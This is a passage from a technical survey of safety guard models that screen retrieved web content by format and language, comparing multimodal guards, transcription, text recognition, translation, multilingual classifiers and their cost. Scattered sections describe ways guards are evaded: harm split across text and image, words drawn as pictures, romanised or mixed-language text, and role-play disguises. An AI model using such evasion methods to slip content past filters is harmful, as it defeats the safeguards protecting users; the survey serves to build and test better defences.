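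Separate verdicts can also miss violations that are split across pages. If two retrieved pages are harmless alone but break the policy together, any guard that judges one page at a time will pass both into the main model's context, even if it reads every format. A check on the accumulated context or the final answer could still catch the combination.

### SingGuard

A guard that receives text and images together still has to learn to look for risks that arise from the combination. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained partly for this purpose. The models have 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters and accept text and images, but not audio or video. Their instructions require them to classify a text and an image as unsafe if the combination shows harmful intent, even when each is harmless alone.

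The training data consisted of about 2.5 million text samples and 600,000 samples that included images. To make joint-risk examples, the team started with a harmful intent and split the evidence for it between a text and an image, so that each looked harmless alone. It used the same method for its test set, SingGuard-Bench, which often requires several steps or specialist knowledge to work out the intent. Several AI models checked the labels.

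SingGuard-Bench has 56,340 examples: 40,663 standalone images, 13,677 items that combine text and images, and 2,000 that test whether a guard follows a changed policy. About 68% of the first two groups are harmless but sensitive, such as medical or artistic material, so a guard can't score well by flagging everything.

The table gives results for the benchmark's "attack" items, which include disguises such as words drawn as pictures as well as joint-risk items, so the scores don't measure joint risk alone. The false-positive rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

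| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 2B | 92% | 5% | 92 |
| SingGuard 8B | 92% | 6% | 90 |
| SingGuard 4B | 67% | 7% | 75 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68% | 4% | 78 |
| LLaVAShield 7B | 98% | 38% | 73 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 37% | 5% | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model | 27% | 1% | 42 |

GuardReasoner-VL caught 92% of the harmful items among the benchmark's ordinary text-image pairs, but good results on those do not reliably predict results on the harder ones. LLaVAShield caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless items. Most illustrated web pages are harmless, so a guard with that rate of false alarms would block a large share of them.

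SingGuard had an advantage because its developers wrote the test and trained the guard on examples made the same way. The 4B model's low recall is hard to explain, since the smaller and larger versions both did much better. Some of the paper's figures may be wrong, because the 4B model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on standalone images match its scores on a multilingual text test to the last digit.

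Bai and colleagues also tested SingGuard on 35 datasets in six groups, and one of its versions had the highest average F1 in every group. On eight datasets that combine text and images, SingGuard's 8B version averaged 90.9, compared with 88.4 for LLaVAShield and 83.5 for GPT-5.1, but LLaVAShield scored higher on five of the eight.

In Wang and colleagues' smaller joint-risk test, GuardReasoner-Omni did far better than OmniGuard, although the two share a base model. This result also suggests that training matters more than access to both formats. Researchers wrote the joint-risk items for both tests, so neither measures how often such items occur on real web pages.

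### Transcribing speech or judging the recording

A transcript may be enough to catch a violation that lies in the words. *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) makes an unusually clean comparison by running the same small toxicity classifier on recordings and on automatic transcripts of them. The classifier was trained on vectors from an encoder that places speech and text in a shared space. The test covered 30 languages, with clips of two to eight seconds.

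The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.79 for recordings and 0.80 for transcripts. The gap was just as small in Hindi, at 0.83 and 0.84, but much larger in English, at 0.63 and 0.75. The difference was clearer in recall. With precision fixed at about 30% in most languages, the classifier caught 48% of toxic clips when it used recordings and 58% when it used transcripts.

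*An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two separately built systems on 300 clips recorded by ten people. The system that transcribed the speech first was 77.0% accurate, compared with 71.4% for the one that judged the sound directly. The direct system was better at locating the hateful passage, which matters if the operator wants to cut only that passage. The passages it marked overlapped the correct ones by 19.6%, compared with at most 16.0% for the transcript system. Overlap here is the time shared by the marked and correct passages, divided by the total time they cover together. Neither system is accurate enough to edit a talk automatically.

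Both tests favour transcripts. The speakers in An and colleagues' test read out written posts, and Costa-jussà and colleagues chose many of their clips because text classifiers had flagged the words. The speech models are also from 2024 or earlier. AudioGuard's results are newer and include a comparison on spoken content alone, in which its text guard judged transcripts while Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio judged the recordings.

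| Share of content verdicts correct | AudioGuard's text guard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 94% | 93% | 85% |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs voices | 96% | 90% | 88% |
| Nemotron-Audio | 86% | 72% | 61% |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Omni-SafetyBench, audio | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| AdvWave | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The transcript route works well here, but the text guard had been trained for the policy categories in AudioSafetyBench, the developers' own test. Kang and colleagues emphasize another result much more, in which AudioGuard scored 83% on the first set and Gemini 3 scored 36%. A correct answer there also required identifying a celebrity or a child from the voice, so the gap mainly reflects speaker recognition. Some of the figures also conflict. On the ElevenLabs set, AudioGuard's accuracy is 89% for voice and content together but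 79% for voice alone, which is impossible if a correct joint answer requires getting both right.

A transcript is of little use when the risk lies in how something is said or in sounds other than speech. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether systems change a decision in 206 conditions where the speaker's voice gives them reason to. A pipeline that combined speech recognition with a text model responded almost the same way to the recordings as to the transcripts, with a difference of 0.01 that could easily be zero. Adding labels for emotion and background sounds raised the difference to only 0.06. Eleven systems that took in audio directly made more use of the voice than the plain pipeline did.

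However, a model with direct access to a recording may not use the speaker's tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes speech models that carry acoustic information internally but make little use of it. Developers can now test guards for this weakness with the 30,000 clips described in *Beyond Content* (2026), whose labels distinguish toxic words from toxic delivery.

The choice for the Hindi talk therefore depends on the policy. If the policy covers dangerous technical instructions, nearly all of the relevant information should be in the words. The operator has more reason to judge the recording as well if the policy covers threats or harassment.

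### Text recognition or the page image

There is less evidence on images of text. Panchal and colleagues compared their KidsNanny pipeline with two guards that classify the image directly, using 44 images whose text largely determined whether they broke a policy on sexual content.

| System | Violating images caught (of 25) | Acceptable images flagged (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with text recognition | 25 | 8 |
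| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 |

With text recognition, the pipeline caught every violating image but also flagged two in five acceptable ones. The sample is tiny, and KidsNanny's developers ran the test themselves. The systems also differ in ways other than text recognition, and ShieldGemma 2's developers had said that risks arising from text and picture together were outside its scope. On the full set of 1,054 images, most without text, adding text recognition and the language model raised KidsNanny's accuracy by only 1.1 points.

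Tests of plain transcription also give some support to using a specialised reader. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) compares ways of turning old printed pages into text. Marker, a document reader trained on page layout and text together, was nearly perfect even on damaged pages. Conventional text recognition did moderately well but made mistakes with multi-column layouts. General vision-language models did worst, and on one type of document a pipeline using MiniCPM-V produced more wrong characters than there were characters on the page.

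These results can't settle the question, because a guard doesn't need to transcribe every letter to judge a page. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026), which presents a model that reads whole pages directly, argues that ordinary text-recognition pipelines also permanently lose visual context, a loss that character counts don't measure. For the scan from the Hindi page, that could mean losing the link between a label and the part of a diagram it names. An operator needs a comparison that runs the same violating pages through text recognition with a text guard and through an image guard. Even outside safety, evaluations of long documents usually test one way of reading pages instead of comparing several, as *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) points out.

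### Gaps inside a single guard

Llama Guard 3 Vision's developers built it to judge conversations about images, which may explain why it marked every standalone image safe when Zhu and colleagues tested it. Its F1 was 0 on all three image sets, but its accuracy ranged from 56% to 75% because that share of the images in each set was safe. An operator who looked only at accuracy could have missed the problem.

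Bai and colleagues measured an F1 of 43 for the same guard on UnsafeBench, a set of images that both teams used, so the zero probably depended on how each team presented the images. But they found that the guard's score varied greatly by subject, from 83 on pornographic images to 19 on violent ones and 0.25 on images of weapons.

Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has a less obvious weakness. It accepts both text and images but seems to rely mostly on the text. In Bai and colleagues' tests, it scored 86 on JailBreakV, a set of attacks that combine text and images, but 12 on VLSBench, where the harm is in the image and the text reveals little of it.

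OpenAI's general moderation model is designed to check text for 13 categories of harm and images for six of those, and it doesn't accept audio. It therefore covers 19 of the 39 combinations of category and format.

An operator can draw the same grid for any system and test each cell with a clearly violating item and a similar harmless one. If the system allows both, it may have a gap there, and if it blocks both, it may be rejecting the whole format. Joint risks need their own test items, submitted exactly as the retrieval software would deliver them, because a guard that catches a harmful pairing of text and picture in one request may miss it when the software sends them separately.

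## One multilingual classifier or translation into English first

Language adds a third dimension to the grid of harm categories and formats. Llama Guard 4, for example, misses far more violating text in other languages than in English. An operator can fix this by translating text into English before the guard checks it or by using a guard trained on those languages.

Suppose the Hindi page contains the sentence "मैं तुम्हें देख लूँगा" (*main tumhe dekh lunga*). It literally means "I will see you", but Hindi speakers use it as a threat, roughly "I'll get you for this".

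If the system translates content on arrival, an English guard classifies only the translation. A threat translated as "I'll get you for this" is easy to flag, but if the same threat is translated as "I will see you", the guard has nothing to flag.

Developers can also translate labelled English threats into Hindi and train a guard on them, so that it classifies Hindi text directly. But a translator may render "I'll get you for this" in stiffer, more literal Hindi than a Hindi speaker would use, so the training data may not include the natural idiom labelled as a threat.

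Transfer lets developers train the guard without examples of Hindi threats. They train it on threats in a few other languages and rely on its base model, which has already processed a lot of ordinary Hindi, to represent a Hindi threat much as it represents those threats. Verma and colleagues' classifier depends on the same effect.

### Translating on arrival

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a system that translates non-English text into English before classifying it. A language detector sends English text straight to the guard model and everything else to a translator, mBART-50, which could already translate 49 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that mBART-50 had been trained on little harmful text, so they fine-tuned it on chatbot answers that Google's translation service had translated into 132 languages. The guard model has 3 billion parameters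 and writes an assessment before its verdict.

BLEU scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

| Languages | BLEU before fine-tuning | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| Already known to mBART-50 | 22.6 | 39.7 |
| New to it | 3.6 | 19.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved translations of the new languages, but they still scored lower than translations of the known languages had before it. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that adding so many languages with limited data may also have made the translator worse at each one.

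To test the whole system, they translated 500 labelled chatbot answers into the 132 languages, which gave about 65,000 items.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 70.4% |
| Recall | 96% | 65% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 23% |

The same guard produced both columns, so translation accounts for nearly all of the difference. The harmful meaning survived in about two-thirds of the violating items (0.65/0.96 ≈ 0.68), by the same multiplication used earlier for conversion errors. The true share may be lower, since the guard probably flagged some garbled items by chance. Each item was also translated twice, out of English and back, whereas a real Hindi page would be translated only once. On the other hand, the translator was trained on Google's translations, which are more regular than what people write.

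Upadhayay and Behzadan also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3, which judges text in its original language, in seven languages that both support. X-Guard was more accurate in Hindi (85% against 73%), Thai (81% against 75%), German and Portuguese, but less accurate in French (70% against 87%), Spanish (71% against 81%) and Italian. Its lower score in French than in Thai is surprising, because mBART-50 already covered all seven languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. A newer translator might well fix these, but an operator can't assume that a widely spoken language will translate well.

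### Translating the training data

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA turned an English safety dataset into training data for nine languages, including Hindi. A language model first picked out examples tied to a particular culture, such as jokes about a local minority. A second model rewrote these for each new culture, and Google Translate translated all the examples into the new language. To catch translations that had lost or gained a violation, the team translated each example back into English and kept it only if an English guard model gave the original and the back-translation the same label.

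The resulting dataset has 386,661 samples. The table gives average F1 across the nine languages on the team's own test set.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier guard, trained in English | 63.92 | 78.96 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.47 | 57.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.78 | 60.54 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.94 | 80.41 |
| CultureGuard | 85.15 | 85.48 |

PolyGuard-Qwen is one of a family of guard models for 17 languages. According to *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), its 1.9 million training examples combine real multilingual conversations with machine translations that people checked. CultureGuard scores only slightly higher than PolyGuard-Qwen on prompts, on a test set made the same way as CultureGuard's own training data.

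Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on both measures. It also scored lower on the other six test sets in the comparison, so an operator who upgraded for image support would have lost accuracy on multilingual text.

NVIDIA's earlier guard and CultureGuard both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model. Without any guard training, that model scored 77.56 on the prompts, almost 14 points higher than the guard trained in English. Training only on English examples apparently made the model worse at judging prompts in other languages.

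The cultural rewriting helped little by comparison. A version trained on plain translations scored 84.84 on prompts, and adding the rewritten examples raised the score to 85.58. Joshi and colleagues rewrote the English text before translating it and kept a fixed list of harm categories, so their method can't add a kind of harm that exists in only one culture. It also can't supply an idiom like *dekh lunga* unless the translator happens to use it.

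### What HaloGuard leaves in English

Translating only the harmful training examples can make a guard flag harmless text in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes Astroware AI's guard for users' prompts in 46 languages. In an early version's training data, non-Latin scripts appeared mainly in harmful examples, and the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers now translate each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that shares its topic and vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose.

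HaloGuard's training data includes examples that disguise a harmful request as, say, role-play or an order from someone in authority. These stay in English because the disguises depend on English phrasing, their labels are less reliable, and not translating them keeps the translated pairs balanced. HaloGuard therefore has to use what it learned about disguises in English to recognize them in Hindi. The translated examples still get automatic changes, such as encodings and altered formatting.

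The developers also held back part of the material in each language, from 10% for well-served languages to 70% for the least-served, to measure how well the guard generalised. The table gives results for the larger, 4-billion-parameter version.

| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Acceptable prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1.3% | 12.7% |
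| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic, Persian, Urdu | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 12.0% | 52.6% |
| Hindi and seven other South Asian languages | 9.3% | 60.7% |

If retrieved pages were wrongly flagged at the same rate as these prompts, a question that retrieved 40 acceptable pages in South Asian languages would lose about 24 of them. The comparison with English is less certain, because the paper's text gives the English false-positive rate as 2.4% instead of 16.1%. The table has no row for the seven African languages, where evidence of transfer would have been most useful.

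The developers blame the false alarms partly on a shortage of harmful examples, which make up 28.7% of the South Asian training data and 45.4% of the English data. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which had far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harm than raise false alarms. The cause could be the quality of the translations or the base model.

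An average score can hide a weakness like this. HaloGuard scored 88.0 on PolyGuard's own test set, slightly better than PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.1, but only two of the set's 17 languages, Hindi and Thai, belong to the two groups where HaloGuard does badly.

### From 13 languages to 100

Joshi and colleagues found that a guard model needs few training languages. Training on two languages gave an average F1 of 79.1 on prompts in 17 languages, and training on four raised it to 84.3. Adding another eight raised it by only one more point.

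To choose training languages for their guard model, CREST, Bansal and Mishra translated a set of prompts into 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. They averaged the vectors for each language and sorted the averages into eight clusters. Hindi, for example, fell into a cluster with other South Asian languages. From each cluster they took one or two well-served languages, 13 in all. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into each, then fine-tuned XLM-R to classify them. The larger version of CREST has about half a billion parameters.

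On six test sets, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 languages it had never seen in guard training. Scores in those languages ranged from 82.6 for Icelandic to 86.3 for Javanese. These averages are inflated because some of the sets contain only harmful requests. On Aegis 2.0, which also has harmless examples, CREST scored 85.2 in English and averaged 81.3 in the unseen languages.

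Transfer works best between related languages. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on six languages in the South Asian cluster, while one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked as well as training on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6). But the Sindhi training data and tests were both machine-translated, so a guard trained on Sindhi written by people might have had a clearer advantage.

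Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on IndicSafe, a safety dataset in several South Asian languages, and on English translations of the same texts. The larger version scored 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on the translations, and the smaller version gained about as much. Because the guard stayed the same, this is better evidence on whether to translate than the comparison between X-Guard and Llama Guard 3. Translation also let them use guards that don't support these languages, and PolyGuard-Qwen scored 91.4 on the English texts.

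For Hindi typed in its own script, a good modern translator followed by a strong English guard is a serious option. Its advantage depends on the translator, and X-Guard's results show how much a weak one can reduce accuracy.

A guard model's long list of supported languages needs checking. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares verdicts from a guard in the Qwen family with human judgments of models' answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. The verdicts matched the human judgments for every answer in Korean, 86% in Bengali and 70% in Swahili. The human judges read the Bengali and Swahili answers in Korean translation, so translation errors may explain some of the disagreement.

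### When a translator or judge refuses

General language models often translate better than older systems, but they may refuse to translate harmful text. HaloGuard's developers lost 5% to 20% of harmful examples per language this way. In one case, a model refused in Swahili when it was asked for a Swahili translation. A keyword check for English refusals missed it, so the refusal entered the data labelled as harmless.

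In a live filter, the same failure could let a violating page through, because if the translator answers "I can't help with that", the English guard checks only that harmless sentence. HaloGuard's developers now use vectors that represent meaning to compare each translation with 16 standard refusals in several languages, and discard translations that match closely. An operator could use a similar check to block or escalate the page. Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem by using Google Translate, which doesn't refuse harmful text.

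Checking whether a translation is faithful can be just as difficult. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that harmful prompts kept their intent in translation. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so they turned the check off for Amharic and some other languages.

Refusals also distort comparisons between judges. When Joshi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-405B, a very large general model, they recorded an "unsafe" verdict whenever it refused to classify a text. This raises the model's recall when the text is harmful and lowers its precision when the text is harmless. They left out GPT-4o and other closed models because the providers' filters blocked the test prompts. An operator who uses such a model to translate could run into the same filters.

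### A guard for one country

Singapore's government took the local approach with the guard it runs for its own text services, described in *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Singaporeans mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil words in an informal variety called Singlish, which general filters handle badly. The guard uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, which a tiny classifier then labels. The classifier was trained on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums.

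The table gives F1 scores on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark.

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported |
| OpenAI's general moderation model | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google's Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 |

OpenAI's moderation model missed unsafe requests that used local slang and acronyms, but LionGuard 2 caught them. It also scored highest in Chinese and Malay, at 87.8 and 78.4, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language. The lead is probably somewhat inflated, because some of the same researchers built the benchmark, RabakBench, around the harm categories that LionGuard 2 uses. But LionGuard 2 also led in Chinese and Malay on a separate set of 391 cases from native speakers.

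Most of the difference came from training on local text. The same classifier averaged 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets.

A classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil, but adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments to its training data lowered the score to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that their translator, GPT-4o-mini, lost the toxicity of the originals or misunderstood the context. Joshi and colleagues had much better results with translated data, but they started from more standard English, used a different translator and removed examples whose labels changed. Operators who translate training data should probably remove such examples too, though this may not be enough for slang.

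Cultural meaning is also a problem for multilingual guards. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset whose labels reflect local norms, CREST's larger version scored 57, PolyGuard-Qwen 76 and Llama Guard 3 27. A translator can put every word of a local insult into correct English without conveying that it is an insult, and a multilingual guard is no more likely to recognize the insult if its training data didn't include it.

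### Mixed languages and Latin letters

Many Hindi speakers would type the threat as "main tumhe dekh lunga" or "mai tumhein dekh loonga", since romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling. These spellings can mislead a language detector, and a multilingual guard trained on Hindi only in Devanagari may also miss the threat.

HaloGuard's training data makes such a gap likely. The instructions to the translator require Devanagari, the script of standard Hindi, and forbid romanised text mixed with English. This keeps the data clean and consistent but excludes text written the way many people write online. HaloGuard's developers acknowledge that it covers mixed-language prompts only partly.

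In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured how a change of script affects guard models in Bangla, a language related to Hindi. They wrote each of 2,049 test prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. One of the guards they tested came from *IndicGuard* (2026) and was trained on culturally adapted examples in South Asian languages.

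| Share of unsafe prompts missed | Bangla script | Mixed words | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Writing the same words in Latin letters roughly doubled the misses of the two best existing guards. BanglaShield, a small classifier that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three versions, missed almost nothing. That result is unlikely to hold on web pages. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are customer-service requests that the team generated from product reviews with fixed templates, so the classifier could do well by recognising the templates and flagging nearly everything else.

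Mixed words caused few extra misses here, perhaps because the team substituted them mechanically and left the rest in Bangla script. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) found that mixing had a larger effect on a hate-speech filter's decisions. They set the filter's thresholds on clean English and then gave it the same content in a mixture of Tamil and English, which changed its decision for 26.5% of items. The share sent for review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and wrongly flagged harmless posts rose from 6.9% to 10.4%.

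General models also perform poorly when both problems occur together. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested them on instructions that mix English with romanised South Asian languages, and most scored below 50% at detecting harm.

Guard models can learn to handle text that mixes languages. On a set of harmful requests that switch between languages, CREST's larger version scored 92.5 and PolyGuard-Qwen 90.6, while Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9. X-Guard is designed to detect texts that place a harmful question in one language between harmless questions in other languages, and it translates each part separately. It classified 83 of 100 such texts correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3. Splitting a text this way is harder when the languages mix within a sentence, as they often do in Singlish.

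For the Hindi page, an operator could convert romanised passages to Devanagari before using either design. Sending both the original and the converted text to the guard would be safer, because the conversion can fail too.

### Less-served languages in images and recordings

A scanned page in Sindhi or a talk in Hausa can expose a filter's weaknesses in both format and language. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts an English benchmark to 12 languages by translating its harmful questions and putting the words into images, for a total of 60,480 samples. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) describes another multilingual set, which pairs questions with photographs or images of text. Both measure whether a multimodal model answers safely, not how many of the images a filter would catch. Comparable tests of filters are hard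 to find, and the images of text that GuardReasoner-Omni handled well were in English.

There is more evidence for speech. Costa-jussà and colleagues compared transcripts with recordings in 30 languages, though only with short clips. Kang and colleagues report that training improved AudioGuard's text classifier in all 17 languages they tried. Their scores don't measure how often speech recognition gives the classifier a usable transcript, which an operator also needs to know.

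Transcription is at least becoming possible for many more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents speech recognition for over 1,600 languages, far more than any guard described here supports. Many of these languages have no standard spelling, and inconsistent spelling was among the most frequent problems in the project's transcripts. A guard could therefore receive a correct transcript of a threat in a spelling absent from its training data, as can also happen with romanised Hindi.

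To measure the combined loss on a small scale, an operator can take passages that the guard judges correctly as typed text, print and scan them, have native speakers read them aloud, and count how many verdicts change.

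## Cost and delay

Each filter and converter that processes the Hindi page uses computing power, and the main model has to wait for the verdicts. Operators also pay for idle models, because a model has to stay loaded on a processor to respond quickly.

### Steps that run together and steps that wait

A text filter can't start until text recognition or translation has produced its input. But the branches for different formats don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. The table uses made-up times for a page with a ten-minute talk.

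| Part of the page | Steps, in order | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Translate (0.5 s), classify (0.1 s) | 0.6 s |
| Scan, as text | Recognise text (1.0 s), translate (0.3 s), classify (0.1 s) | 1.4 s |
| Scan, as a picture | Classify (0.2 s) | 0.2 s |
| Talk | Transcribe (20 s), translate (2 s), classify (0.2 s) | 22.2 s |

The operator pays for every step, but the main model waits only for the slowest branch:

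processing = 0.6 + 1.4 + 0.2 + 22.2 = 24.4 s

delay = longest branch = 22.2 s

Faster text recognition would save a little money here but wouldn't shorten the delay. The operator could shorten it by splitting the talk into pieces and transcribing them simultaneously. If the main model will only read the text, the operator can skip the talk.

When any one filter can block a page, the system can block it as soon as one filter flags it. A page can pass only after every filter has finished, so harmless pages, which are the majority, take the longest. A check for risks that arise from a page's parts in combination also has to wait until all the parts are available.

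Some chains are longer than these. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, offers a service that converts files to text for them. According to its change log, *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*, the service resizes an image, runs an object detector, and gives the detected objects to a vision model, which writes a description. Each step needs the result of the previous one. The service uses only the first frame of an animated GIF, so a filter that reads the description can't catch anything in the later frames.

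A unified guard replaces these chains with a single request, but the model still works in stages. Red Hat's *Expanding AI beyond text* (2026) calls models that handle every format "heterogeneous pipelines", in which one stage's output feeds the next. An encoder must process the talk before the language model can classify it. The guard saves time mainly because it doesn't write out a transcript and a translation word by word.

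An operator can also screen all the pages for a question in parallel, but then the main model can't start until the slowest check finishes. If each check independently has a 5% chance of taking more than two seconds, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the answer can be delayed even when the median check is fast.

Busy services also add delays. Cloudflare lets developers ask for a request to fail immediately instead of waiting in a queue, but after a failure, a filter has to hold the page back and try again.

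### Paying for idle models

Rarely used components can cost more per item than heavily used ones. Suppose an operator rents a GPU for $2 an hour to run a speech recogniser for Sindhi. That is $48 a day, or $1 per recording if 48 recordings arrive that day and a tenth of a cent if 48,000 do. A pipeline with 24 components may contain many that are almost always idle.

Operators can reduce the waste by running several models on one GPU. Cloudflare's Omni platform does this for small or rarely used models, assigning them more memory in total than the GPU has and starting and stopping them as needed. This leaves less hardware idle, but the first Sindhi recording of the day may take longer to process if the recogniser has to load first.

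A unified guard spreads its fixed cost over all traffic. But if nearly every retrieved page is plain text, the operator keeps a video-capable model loaded and rarely uses it for video. It could be cheaper to run a small text filter and pay per request for a larger guard to handle everything else.

### Clef-omni's price and delay

In October, Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef-omni with full multimodality* (2026) announced a model that can be rented this way. Clef-omni accepts text, images, audio and video together. This "decision model" takes content and up to 64 questions, and returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. An operator could use one question for each rule in a policy.

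According to Le Fil IA's *Cloudflare présente Clef-omni* (2026), Cloudflare adapted Clef-omni from Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni by removing the part that generates speech and training small sets of additional weights, leaving the main network unchanged. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. It therefore takes little computation to run, but all 30 billion parameters have to stay in memory and take up about 64 gigabytes.

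The reported median delays are about 130 milliseconds for text, 150 for images and 1.5 seconds for a 21-second video with sound. Cloudflare's change log gives much shorter times of about 20 milliseconds for text, under 100 for images and about 300 for the same video. The log doesn't explain the difference, so an operator should measure the delay from its own servers.

The text figures probably come from short inputs. Cloudflare reports delays by input length for Clef, a related model with 27 billion parameters that accepts text and images. Its median delay is 152 milliseconds for about 800 tokens, 305 for 3,400 and 1,635 for 16,000. Interpolating linearly between the last two figures gives about 0.8 seconds for an 8,000-token page.

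The next table shows the cost of processing ten such pages, 80,000 tokens in all, at Cloudflare's rates. Clef-flash is the smallest Clef model, with 9 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 is a large general model that could be the main model.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash | $0.038 | $0.003 |
| Clef-omni | $0.150 | $0.012 |
| Clef | $0.240 | $0.019 |
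| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.112 |

If GLM-5.3 is going to read the ten pages anyway, checking them with Clef-omni adds about 11% to the cost of reading them. Using a second instance of GLM-5.3 as the judge doubles that cost. Cloudflare also limits standard accounts to 20 requests a minute for each of its "frontier" models, so judging 40 pages one at a time with such a model would use two minutes' allowance.

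Clef-omni accepts 64,000 tokens per request, too few for ten pages. Clef-flash accepts 24,000, enough for two pages and a policy. Sending each page separately is usually better anyway, because the operator then knows which page to block. But every request includes the policy and questions, and sending a 1,000-token policy ten times would raise Clef-omni's bill from $0.012 to $0.0135.

### An hour-long lecture

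Media limits are tighter. According to Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents, one request can hold four images, four audio clips of 300 seconds each and two videos of 60 seconds each. A page with 20 photographs therefore needs five requests.

The audio of an hour-long lecture fills exactly 12 clips, which take three requests. If the operator overlaps neighbouring clips by ten seconds to avoid cutting sentences in half, the lecture needs 13 clips and a fourth request. As video, the lecture takes 60 clips and 30 requests.

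If delay grows in proportion to length, at 1.5 seconds for every 21 seconds of video, the lecture takes more than four minutes when the requests run one after another:

3,600 / 21 × 1.5 ≈ 257 s

If all 30 requests run at once, the wait falls to about nine seconds. With the change log's faster figure, the wait is about 51 seconds if the requests run one after another and two seconds if they run at once. Either way, no request covers the whole lecture, so the model could miss a violation that depends on combining remarks made half an hour apart.

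Language may be a bigger obstacle than price for the Hindi talk. Qwen's list of speech input languages for the base model includes Urdu but not Hindi. Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so Clef-omni may handle much of the talk, but an operator can't assume it will. Cloudflare's published benchmarks mostly cover tasks such as sorting customers' questions, and provide little evidence of how well the model recognises hazardous content.

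### What a cascade saves and loses

A cascade lowers the average cost because only some items reach the expensive model. Let c1 be the cost of the first stage per item, c2 the cost of the second, and p the share of items passed on. Every item incurs c1, and a share p also incurs c2:

average cost = c1 + p × c2

If the first stage costs 1% as much per item as the second and passes on 5% of items, the average cost per item is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 times that of the second stage. This is 94% less than the cost of sending every item to the second stage.

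The saving reduces recall. A violating item has to get past two hurdles: the first stage must pass it on, with probability r1, and the second must then flag it, with probability r2. So:

recall = r1 × r2 = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise recall above 0.90, because it never receives the items that the first stage lets through.

The loss grows if the first stage can't read a format. Suppose that a tenth of all violations are in recordings, and that a text-only first stage treats every recording as clean. Recall falls to 0.9 × 0.855, or about 0.77. The operator can send recordings straight to the second stage instead. If they also make up a tenth of the traffic, then:

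recall = 0.9 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

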